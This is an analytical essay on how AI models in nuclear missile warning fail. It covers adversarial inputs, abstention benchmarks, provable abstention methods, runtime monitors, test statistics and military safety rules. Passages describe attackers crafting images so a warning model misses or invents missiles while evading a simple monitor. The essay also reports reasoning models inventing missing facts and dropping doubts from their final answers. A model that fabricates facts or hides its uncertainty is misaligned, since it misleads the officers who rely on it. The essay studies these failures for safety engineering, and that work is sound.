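The attacker also chooses which kind of error the model makes. A country planning a surprise attack would want the model to report nothing while its missiles were rising, while a third party hoping to start a war between two other countries would want it to report missiles that were not there. The same network may be vulnerable to both attacks, so calling it fail-safe or fail-deadly makes sense only for accidental faults.

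Running several copies of the model does not help, because an input that causes an error in one copy causes the same error in all of them. This is a common-cause failure, even though no part is damaged. Models with different designs and training data offer more protection, but attacks on one network often work on others that perform the same task.

Hein and colleagues tested one defence, which was to include altered noise in the training. This cut the ten-class photograph network's average confidence on such noise from 100 to 11 percent, close to the 10 percent of an even guess. The defence was weaker for altered versions of real photographs, where confidence fell only to 63 percent. These networks were small and date from 2018, so the figures may not apply to current networks.

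In the 2026 benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, training on deliberately altered inputs also made a network more resistant to ordinary sensor faults. The faults raised the network's average error by 72 percent without this training and by 25 percent with it. The benchmark did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence, the case that matters most for a military system.

### Whether language models decline to answer

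*Abstention* is a model's explicit refusal to answer, and large language models can abstain by stating that they don't know. If a model summarised warning reports for officers, abstention would be a valuable way to fail, because the officers would know to look elsewhere. Fujimoto and Benz note that American plans for linking military command systems include NC3, and that defence contractors have formed partnerships with companies that make advanced models. These plans and partnerships make abstention a less remote concern, though they don't show that a language model will interpret missile warnings.

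*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. Some questions rested on a false premise, some had no known answer, and others left out essential information. One gives the dose of a dog's medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but does not state her weight. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and on a sample it agreed with human judges 88 percent of the time.

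The models abstained on nearly all of a set of questions with no known answer, but on almost none of a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were based on, even in mathematics and science, where the training had made their answers more accurate.

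In some tests, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, much as a dead sensor deprives a system of data. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Invented facts are less predictable than a constant zero in place of a radar reading, because they can be wrong in any direction.

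Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded definite answers. The models' intermediate reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it cannot. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often when given written instructions describing when to decline. They thought this useful in practice but unlikely to fix the underlying weakness.

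A designer might instead measure the model's confidence in its answer and withhold the answer below some threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that a single threshold is not enough, because a model can have low confidence in its answer to an answerable question and high confidence in its answer to an unanswerable one. Detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal. The models in that study had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

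The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions. One offered the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain, and the other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. The table shows how often four of the models abstained.

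| Model | Correct answer offered | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically significant for just two, Astra and Fable 5.1. The question set is small, and language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

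Astra's abstentions are a poor indicator of whether the correct answer was among the options. If questions with and without the correct answer are equally common, about 54 percent of its abstentions come from questions without it, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is partly because Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false when the correct answer is among the options, even though a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain.

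Of the two ChatGPT models in the table, Terra chose a wrong answer 98.5 percent of the time when no correct option was available, and Astra did so about 26 percent of the time. If a designer replaced Terra with Astra, the system would usually give no answer in these cases instead of nearly always giving a wrong one. Whether that made a launch more or less likely would depend on what the rest of the system did when no answer arrived.

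## Whether a failure direction can be specified for a learned component

Designers can fix the failure direction of a learned component for faults that a separate device can detect, such as a dead processor or a reading outside its physical range. The harder cases are inputs that look normal but differ from the training data in some way that matters. For these, designers can at best limit the average error, under assumptions that a missile-warning system would struggle to meet. A sceptic would go further and argue as follows:

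1. To specify a failure direction, a designer has to name the possible faults and fix the output under each.
2. Only the training data fixes what a learned function does, so nobody has chosen its output for inputs unlike that data.
3. Nobody can list those unfamiliar inputs in advance or reliably detect them when they arrive.
4. Designers therefore cannot specify a failure direction for a learned component.

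### Covering faults that nobody has named

Designers of simple hardware do not need to name every fault. They can design a weak link, for example, without listing every possible fire. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) likewise requires a ground-launched missile system to stay in a safe state, or return to one, when "any component in a critical signal path fails". An engineer can meet such a requirement if the unnamed faults share an effect that the design can use, such as a loss of power. Unfamiliar inputs to a neural network have no obvious shared effect like this. A network that misreads an image draws the same power and produces the same kind of output as one that reads it correctly.

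Accidents can also happen without a broken part, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that traditional hazard analysis suits systems that fail through broken parts and behave mostly deterministically, and that AI systems often do neither. The point about broken parts matters more here, because a trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input but can give a wrong output with every part intact.

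### Training a cautious default

Besides the training data, engineers choose a network's structure and the scoring rule used to train it, and both affect how it handles unfamiliar inputs. For example, they can build a network whose estimate of the likelihood of an attack never rises when the radar return falls. For small networks, including a prototype for avoiding aircraft collisions, researchers have proved that the output stays within set limits over a whole range of inputs. But such guarantees have to be defined in terms of the inputs, and nobody can specify which combinations of pixels make up a missile.

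The scoring rule can make abstention the default. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. If half the training examples are attacks, a model that always gives the same answer loses 1.5 points on average, so the best constant response is to abstain. If the network drifts toward the best constant response on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues found for ordinary predictions, it should drift toward abstention. When they tested networks that could abstain, the networks did so more often as the inputs became less familiar.

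This scheme breaks down when attacks are rare. If only 1 percent of the examples are attacks, a model that always answers "no attack" earns 0.99 points from the quiet cases and loses 0.04 on the attacks, for an average of 0.95. The best constant response is then "no attack" rather than the cautious default. To restore that default, the engineers would have to deduct more than 99 points for a missed attack. With a penalty that large, the model should also abstain on familiar images whenever it estimates the chance of an attack at more than about 1 percent, which could make it useless on an ordinary day.

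Training can give a learned component a preferred failure direction but cannot yet guarantee that it will fail that way. Some unfamiliar images move a network's output away from the constant guess it defaults to, and an attacker can search for such images.

### Abstention with a proof

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues found a way to prove something about inputs of any kind, including inputs that an enemy has chosen with full knowledge of the model. In Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, the learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of new inputs without labels. It may refuse to classify some of the batch. The method, which they call Rejectron, works as follows:

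1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of rules for a rival that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a small share of the new inputs.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again among the rest.
4. When no such rival remains, stop and classify whatever is left.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. The true rule fits every training example, so it is always a possible rival. If the classifier were wrong on more than the allowed share of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have continued. The method also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs of the same kind.

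A one-dimensional case shows how this could work for missile warning, where no data set contains a real large-scale attack. Suppose a single reading measures brightness, all attacks fall within one unknown interval of brightness, and all the training examples are quiet days. The attack interval must then lie in a gap between training readings. The learner declines to classify new readings in any gap that contains more than, say, five of them, and answers "no attack" everywhere else. It can make at most five errors, all of them missed attacks, so its failure direction is known in advance.

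The general guarantee needs a lot of data. Let n be the number of training examples and also the number of new inputs. Let d be the *VC dimension* of the family of rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. Apart from a very small extra term, the guaranteed limit on errors, as a share of the batch, is

**ε = √(2d × log₂(2n) ÷ n)**

Intervals on a line have a VC dimension, d, of 2, and a limit of 1 percent takes about 830,000 training examples and as many new inputs. The VC dimension of a large neural network can run into the millions, and with d at one million, the same limit takes about 800 billion of each. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some families of rules, any method needs about four times as much data to halve the limit.

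The guarantee has other costs that matter more for nuclear warning than the amount of data:

- The learner needs the batch before it decides what to reject. At one image a second, 830,000 images would take more than nine days to collect.
- A limit of 1 percent on that batch allows 8,300 errors. A surprise attack might appear in only a few hundred images, so the method could misclassify all of them and still keep within its limit.
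- The method has no fixed limit on how much of the batch it rejects. If it rejects 1 percent of ordinary inputs and war changes 60 percent of what the sensors record, it may reject up to 61 percent.
- The correct label must depend only on the input and must not change. The plume of a research rocket and that of a missile can look the same, so an image may not settle whether there is an attack. If even the best rule in the family is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the provable limit on errors and rejections is on the order of the square root of that, or 10 percent.

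In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and then added capitals to the test set. A version of the method that needs no labels kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals. A military user would want to know about the few unfamiliar inputs it accepted.

### Accepting or refusing the whole batch

In testable learning with distribution shift, a simpler scheme, the learner compares the new inputs with the training data and either refuses the whole batch or accepts it and supplies a classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets two requirements, each of which must hold with high probability. *Soundness* means that if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the new inputs is below a chosen limit. *Completeness* means that the learner accepts if the new inputs come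 from the same distribution as the training data. The paper makes no assumptions about the new inputs.

One test compares the moments of the training data and the new data, which are averages of the inputs, of their squares and of their products. If the training readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the new readings have a standard deviation of 1.3, the learner can reject the new batch without any correct labels for it. If enough moments match, any simple rule that did well on the training data must do about as well on the new data.

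The main advance is in computing time. Goldwasser's method has to find the best-fitting rule in a family, which may take impractically long even for simple families. Klivans and colleagues give algorithms with known running times for several families, including decision trees and rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary. But their proofs assume that the training inputs follow a standard bell-shaped distribution or a similarly regular one, which satellite images do not. For some other families, such as rules whose answer can only switch from "no" to "yes" as inputs rise, they proved that every learner of this kind needs time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, 100 on-or-off inputs would require about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whereas ordinary learning without the test takes closer to 2¹⁰.

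A refusal is an explicit signal, so engineers can connect it to whatever fallback they choose, much as a reactor's protection system can trigger a shutdown. But completeness guarantees acceptance only for a batch that follows the training distribution exactly, so the first snowfall of winter could cause a refusal even if the classifier would have handled it well. Soundness covers only average performance across a batch. One decisive image in a million barely changes any statistical moment, so the learner could accept the batch and still misclassify that image.

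### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that reliably recognised each unfamiliar input individually would not have to wait for a batch. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, examines whether a learner can acquire this ability from familiar examples alone. Detection is *learnable* in their sense if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the training set grows, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are within a stated range of possibilities.

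If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, a detector cannot, in general, learn to tell them apart. For example, a rocket plume at brightness 50 may belong to a known type or a new one, and no detector can distinguish two types that produce the same reading. Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones.

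Suppose, for example, that every training reading lies between 0 and 60. In one case, readings from familiar sources occasionally reach 70 but didn't in training. In another, every reading between 60 and 70 comes from a new weapon. The training data is the same in both cases, so a detector that classifies a reading of 65 correctly in one case will misclassify it in the other. More data may show how to classify 65, but there will still be gaps elsewhere.

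For standard fully connected networks, and inputs that do not overlap, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is of little practical help. The number of possible images with just 100 pixels and 256 shades per pixel is 241 digits long, and the theorem guarantees success only as the training set grows without limit. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

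These results are consistent with the guarantees for abstention because Fang's detector has a harder task. It is trained only on familiar inputs and must flag every unfamiliar input. Goldwasser's learner is given a batch of new inputs, and it may either reject a harmless unfamiliar image or classify it correctly.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture of Fang's group. They showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that OOD detection can be learned, even with no limit set in advance on the number of training examples. One of the conditions they found sufficient is a known *margin*, a minimum distance between every unfamiliar input and every familiar one. If the margin is 10 units, any input less than 10 units from a training example must be familiar. The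 detector accepts those inputs and rejects all others.

This detector has a chosen failure direction. While the margin holds, its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs, and these become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Detection can therefore be reliable, but only if someone establishes that the margin exists. A state designing a new missile or decoy has a strong incentive to make it resemble something the other side already considers harmless, and that resemblance removes the margin.

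### A simple device around the model

Engineers can put a *runtime monitor* beside the model instead of making the model abstain. The monitor is a simpler device that checks a stated condition and switches to a fixed fallback when the condition fails. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) describes a basic version for conventional software. A small dedicated processor between the main computer and the weapon checks for a regular "keep alive" message and deactivates all the critical functions if the messages stop for a set time. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the small processor, and have less to prove about the reliability of some of the larger software.

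The same arrangement works for a neural network, because the monitor does not depend on how the network reaches its answers. The table covers six faults in a warning model whose monitor checks for missing data, impossible values and repeated frames.

| Fault | What the monitor measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's processor stops | No keep-alive message | Fallback |
| The radar link goes dead | Missing data | Fallback |
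| The camera sends one frame over and over | Frames with no change at all | Fallback |
| A sensor drifts within its normal range | Nothing unusual | The model's answer stands |
| A new missile has an ordinary brightness and speed | Nothing unusual | The model's answer stands |
| An intruder alters a few pixels | Nothing unusual | The model's answer stands |

Designers have specified the failure direction in the first three rows as firmly as in any other equipment, provided the monitor works. The monitor makes no difference in the last three rows.

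The protection a monitor adds depends on the share of faults it can detect. Suppose a model alone would give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 days. A monitor that detects 99 percent of the causes cuts this to once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. But if engineers measured the 99 percent on a list of simulated faults and the real share is 50 percent, the interval is 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Engineers therefore still need to name the faults when they specify the monitor. They could use a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs as the monitor, but it would be a second learned component with the same weakness.

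A stronger arrangement limits what the model's output can do. If the model can only put a message on a screen, no input can make it arm a missile directly, whether or not anyone anticipated that input. The model can still mislead the person who reads the screen. Under the Air Force's software manual, a component that carries a launch-related signal similarly has no safety impact on that signal if encryption protects the signal and the component cannot interpret or meaningfully alter it.

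### What a clean test record proves

An engineer who cannot specify a model's behaviour might try to measure it. Suppose that the model fails independently with probability p in each trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is the one for which

**e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n**

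After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

The next table applies the rule to four limits from the Air Force's hardware manual. The limits cover faults in weapon systems, not mistakes by a warning model, but they show the standard the Air Force sets for equipment that can ready or launch a weapon.

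| Event | Maximum probability | Trials without a failure | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false signal that a missile's navigation is valid | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| An accidental prearm command | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's motor | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 11 months |
| An accidental programmed launch | 1 in 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 95,000 years |

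One trial a second is generous, since the last three limits apply to the whole service life of a missile or of the vehicle that carries the weapon. Designers can combine independent safeguards, as they do in a warhead, because no engineer demonstrates a failure rate of 1 in a trillion by testing a finished system. Three safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 cases would reach the limit, and each would need only 30,000 test trials. This calculation does not apply to three copies of one network, because they are not independent.

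The trials also have to be independent. Three million video frames from 1,000 scenes are closer to 1,000 trials than to 3 million, and 1,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of only 0.3 percent on the failure rate.

Above all, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a model passes 3 million trials on peacetime images. In a crisis, one image in 1,000 shows something the test never included, and the model gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate is now 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the bound from the test.

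Within the tested conditions, a test can show which way a model tends to fail as well as how often, if engineers count false alarms and missed attacks separately. Three million quiet images with no false alarm would put an upper bound of 1 in a million on the false-alarm rate. With only 300 recordings of test launches and no misses, the upper bound on the rate of missed launches would be 1 in 100. The evidence will nearly always be thinner for missed attacks, because engineers can collect unlimited examples of quiet days but have no examples of real attacks.

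### What rule-makers require

The Air Force's two manuals require of weapon equipment much of what the sceptic considers impossible for learned components. The hardware manual requires a missile's "arm" and "safe" commands to be separate signals, so the absence of one never counts as the other. A classifier that must answer either "attack" or "no attack" cannot withhold both answers, so it would need a third output for missing or unusable data. If a guided missile cannot validate its navigation, the weapon must prevent a nuclear yield. The software manual requires the system to treat a program as not loaded until it receives confirmation that loading succeeded.

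The software manual would be hard for a large neural network to satisfy:

- Its definition of software includes external parameters and data files that affect what a weapon system does, which would presumably cover a network's learned values.
- Independent reviewers must evaluate the source code itself, and all of it, including code that another program generated, should be "intelligible and easily audited". Reviewers can read the short program that runs a network, but its millions of learned values tell them little about what it will do.
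- Software must not be able to modify its own instructions. A network with fixed values could comply, but one that kept learning in service would at least go against the purpose of the rule.

A programme office can apply for a deviation from any of these requirements. The requirements also cover only some software, mainly programs that handle data used to target, authorise, arm, launch, release, monitor or make safe a weapon. A model that interprets satellite images for officers in a warning centre does not clearly fit any of these categories, although a wrong answer from it could contribute to a launch.

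The requirements may have changed. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day meeting at which more than 80 specialists rewrote the software manual, partly to keep up with new technology. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* dates the work to June 2025, with publication expected later that year.

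Civil regulators have been more open to learned components, though they have mostly offered general principles. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It covers civil uses such as power plants and is not binding. The regulators suggest judging a use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is, and they advise developers to build on established safety engineering. A model that shuts down a reactor would therefore face much more scrutiny than one that schedules maintenance.

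ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, addresses the question more directly. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as a reactor's protection system, responding correctly. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second class needs additional properties and methods, which developers can identify. For the third, nobody can yet identify such methods. A large image classifier would belong in the second class at best. The report is only guidance, and ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements.

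Leveson in effect rejects the middle class for nuclear command, because she doesn't expect even new safety analysis methods to make AI trustworthy in the foreseeable future. The standards bodies' approach is more useful to an engineer with a small network, a limited range of inputs and a reliable fallback. But the proofs and the test arithmetic better support Leveson's position when a model must recognise an attack unlike any in its training data.

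### What would match a weak link

In a burning warhead, the heat should disable the weapon before the strong link fails. A learned component would have an equivalent safeguard only if some property of an unfamiliar input disabled the model before making its answer wrong.

Garov and Chaudhuri's margin suggests how this might work. Suppose engineers could show that a model answers correctly for every input within 10 units of a training example, and a simple circuit rejected everything more than 8 units away. The circuit would always reject inputs before they were far enough from the training examples for the model to fail. Engineers wouldn't need a list of unfamiliar inputs, and the circuit could lock the model out until a person reset it.

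Temperature predicts when a capacitor will melt in any kind of fire, but researchers have no comparable scale for when an image classifier will fail. The obvious candidate is the difference between images' pixels, but it does not reliably match differences in what the images show. A missile over snow and the same missile over desert differ greatly in their pixels, while an image of a missile and a carefully altered copy that the network labels "no launch" can be almost identical. Researchers would need a measure of distance that an enemy could not exploit with a deceptive image, and a proof that the model is right about every image within a given distance. They have such proofs only for small changes to individual images, and mostly for small networks.

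The component would also need a safe state to fail into. A burned warhead can stay inert indefinitely while the rest of the arsenal still works. But a warning model that rejects its inputs may reject all of them at once, perhaps in the first minutes of a war. That is acceptable only if the officers can work from the separate satellite and radar reports for as long as the outage lasts, and have practiced doing so regularly.

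## Why the same component error blocks launch in one system and promotes it in another

Even if a model rejected every unfamiliar input, the system's response would still depend on the equipment and people that receive the rejection. An engineer who knows how often a component fails, and what it outputs when it does, may still not know which way the whole system fails. That depends on the output's *polarity*, which is whether it moves the system toward launch or away from it. To find the polarity, an engineer holds all the other inputs fixed, changes that output, and checks whether the change can turn "no launch" into "launch".

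### One link detector in two chains

Suppose two countries install the same model, which monitors a radio channel to detect whether a command post is still transmitting. The model is always right on a clear channel, but on a noisy one it wrongly reports silence 1 percent of the time.

One country's forces launch only on a coded go-order, as Strategic Air Command's bombers did. When the model reports a transmission, the receiver passes the signal to a decoder, which saves the crews from listening to static. Let T be true if the model reports a transmission, G if the decoder finds a valid order, and H if the crew acts:

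**launch = T and G and H**

The other country's forces retaliate after a loss of contact. Their launch condition is Perimeter's, with advance authorisation (P), explosion reports (E), and the model's output in place of the contact signal:

**launch = P and E and (not T) and H**

The word "not" reverses the polarity of the model's output.

| Model's error | Go-order chain | Loss-of-contact chain |
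|---|---|---|
| Reports silence while the post is transmitting | The order never reaches the crew, and the forces stay idle | One launch condition becomes true |
| Reports a transmission after the post is destroyed | The decoder receives noise and rejects it | The launch condition stays false, and nobody retaliates |

Neither error causes a launch by itself. But nuclear explosions disturb radio signals, so when E is true in the loss-of-contact chain, the channel is likely to be noisy and the model is most likely to make its mistake.

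Repeating the check also has opposite effects in the two chains. Suppose the model judges the channel once a minute and its errors are independent. If the command post repeats a go-order every minute, the chance that the crew misses it three times in a row is 1 in a million. In the loss-of-contact chain, if a single report of silence counts as loss of contact, an hour of noise means 60 checks and a 45 percent chance of at least one false silence. If the designers require three silences in a row, the chance of a false alarm in that hour falls to about 1 in 17,000. This protection disappears if the same burst of noise causes all three errors.

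The choice of fallback depends on the chain too. If the model's processor stops, a runtime monitor can hold T at a fixed value. "Silent" is fail-safe in the go-order chain because it blocks launch, but fail-deadly in the loss-of-contact chain, where it promotes launch and "transmitting" blocks it. However, falling back to "transmitting" in the loss-of-contact chain lets an attacker who can trip the monitor prevent retaliation.

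These formulas have three or four inputs, so anyone can trace the polarity by hand, but a national command system is much harder to trace. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise during a real crisis.

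### One warning model with two uses

A designer who knows which chain the link detector is in can choose a safe fallback for it. A model that serves two purposes at once may have no safe fallback. Suppose a warning model outputs "attack" or "no attack", and this output is used both in a recommendation to launch missiles and to instruct bomber bases whether to disperse their aircraft to other airfields, so that one warhead cannot destroy them all.

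The two uses need different amounts of evidence. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of acting when there is no attack, and M the cost of not acting when there is one. Acting is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

**p > F ÷ (F + M)**

Dispersing bombers unnecessarily wastes fuel and tires the crews, but bombers caught on the ground are lost. If losing them is 49 times as bad as dispersing them needlessly, the bases should disperse them when p is above 2 percent. A mistaken launch recommendation could start a nuclear war, while waiting may lose only some of the missiles. If the mistake is 99 times as bad as that loss, the threshold for recommending launch is 99 percent. These ratios are invented, but any plausible ones leave a wide gap between the thresholds. When p is in that gap, the bases should disperse the bombers, but the missiles should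 not be launched.

A model with only two possible answers cannot produce that result, whichever answer the designer chooses as the fallback.

| Fallback when the model fails | Bombers | Launch recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No attack" | Stay at their bases, exposed if an attack is under way | None |
| "Attack" | Disperse | Launch, perhaps with no attack under way |
| "Unknown", with separate rules for each use | Disperse | None |

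Dispersing the bombers, as in the third row, solves the problem only for a while. Dispersed crews tire, and scattered airfields have fewer guards and mechanics, so dispersal does not meet the definition of a safe state. An enemy that can blind a satellite could force the bombers to disperse whenever it liked and study how they did it. Rivals may also respond to a dispersal by raising their alert level.

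A designer could instead have the model output a probability and apply the two thresholds to it. A fallback of 50 percent would then work like "unknown". But the fallback covers only failures that the surrounding equipment detects. On an unfamiliar image, the model may output 99.9 percent, which triggers both the dispersal and the launch recommendation, or 0.1 percent, which leaves the bombers exposed.

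### When the output goes to a person

Most proposals put an officer between the model and any action. The officer also has to interpret what it means when the model outputs nothing, and the right interpretation depends on what the model is for.

Suppose a radar station's report suggests a 10 percent chance of attack, and an officer checks a separate model that raises alerts. When it is working, the model detects 90 percent of attacks and gives a false alert in 1 percent of quiet cases. If no alert appears, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of an attack from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But if the model has stopped working, the missing alert is not evidence, and the probability is still 10 percent. An officer who doesn't know the model has stopped will be wrongly reassured, and may not wake the commander or move the bombers.

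A model that dismisses false alarms has the opposite effect. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses a tracked object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Suppose that 1 in 100 tracks is a real missile, and that a filter marks as false 95 percent of the false tracks and 2 percent of the real ones. When the filter is working, an unmarked track has a 17 percent chance of being a missile. If the filter has crashed, every track is unmarked and the chance is still 1 percent. An officer who assumes the filter is working will take the missing mark as partial confirmation of an attack.

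The two failures look the same on the screen, but one makes the officer less likely to launch and the other more likely. A separate indicator that the model is out of service, like the yellow light on the Bomb Alarm System, would prevent both mistakes, provided the equipment can detect the failure.

### Where AI is proposed or in use

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025, Texas National Security Review) says that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026, Federation of American Scientists) says that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). However, US Strategic Command has begun exploring how AI could speed up human decisions. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon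 has concentrated on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but has also made progress on using AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

Work on missile warning is further along. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss.

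Hays and Agahi describe several uses whose errors would have different polarities. The table gives one or two plausible errors for each.

| Use | Possible error | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Combining satellite and radar warnings | Reports an attack that is not happening | Toward launch |
| Finding faulty sensors | Marks a sound sensor as faulty during an attack | Away from launch |
| Rerouting messages around damaged links | Loses a launch order | Away from launch |
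| Rerouting messages around damaged links | Loses a cancellation | Toward launch |
| Assessing surviving forces after a strike | Reports working missiles as destroyed | Depends on how leaders react |
| Predicting which parts will wear out | Overlooks a worn part | Usually away from launch |

When the message router loses a message, the error can block or promote launch, depending on what the message said. The effect of a wrong damage report depends on the leaders who receive it. They might hold back because they think they have too few weapons for an effective reply, or launch the rest before they lose those too.

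Hays sorts possible uses into three risk levels. The highest includes AI-directed strikes without human authorisation, and threat assessments by opaque models that leave people less time to decide. The middle level includes message routing that bypasses important decision-makers, and the lowest includes maintenance schedules and training simulators. The levels reflect how bad the consequences could be, but not whether an error would block or promote launch. Hays also wants systems to degrade gracefully, so that one failed component does not bring down the others. That makes a system more fail-operational but does not determine which way it fails.

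### Whether the rest can work without it

Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky:

- mistakes have small consequences;
- companies are pursuing something similar commercially;
- people have time to review the output;
- someone can check the output against a clear truth;
- operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system;
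- independent means exist to limit the worst results of a failure.

He doesn't try to put these conditions on a common scale. The more of them an application meets, the more likely it is to make sense. This is a reasonable way to compare proposals, but a simple count could mislead. A model that combines warnings might meet the commercial condition, since companies also merge sensor data, and operators might be able to separate it. It could still be dangerous if officers had only a few minutes to review its output.

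The fifth condition comes closest to a rule about failure. Lin explains that people and systems should be able to carry on competently if the AI fails or is unavailable. A filter for false tracks would meet this condition if officers could still see the unfiltered tracks and had practised working with them. A model that replaced the separate satellite and radar reports with one combined answer would not meet it.

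Separation helps only once someone knows that the AI has failed, because operators have no reason to disconnect a model whose error they haven't noticed. Lin's sixth condition partly addresses this problem by requiring that people be able to recognise and correct a dangerous condition independently of the AI. Disconnecting a component can also block or promote launch. If operators remove the link detector from the loss-of-contact chain, T has no value, and the remaining equipment must treat the missing value as either silence or a transmission.

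Lin's example of a hidden error is the false alarm of November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working US command computer and the screens showed a Soviet attack. He argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape imitates everything the sensors would show. Only someone who looked beyond that data could tell the warning was false.

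The effect of an error depends on where the AI gets its data. By most accounts, officers in 1979 checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. A model that took its data straight from those sensors would also have found nothing, while a model that took its data from the computer with the tape would have wrongly confirmed an attack. The error reaches only the second model, even though the output of both has the same polarity.

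### What governments have promised

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in how far they reach back from the launch decision:

- In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025.
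- Britain, France and the United States used similar words in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a separate strategy that year, Britain promised "human political control" of its weapons whatever use it made of AI.
- In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
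- Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 sets out a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names the validation of messages from command authorities as one area of concern, and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision as another.

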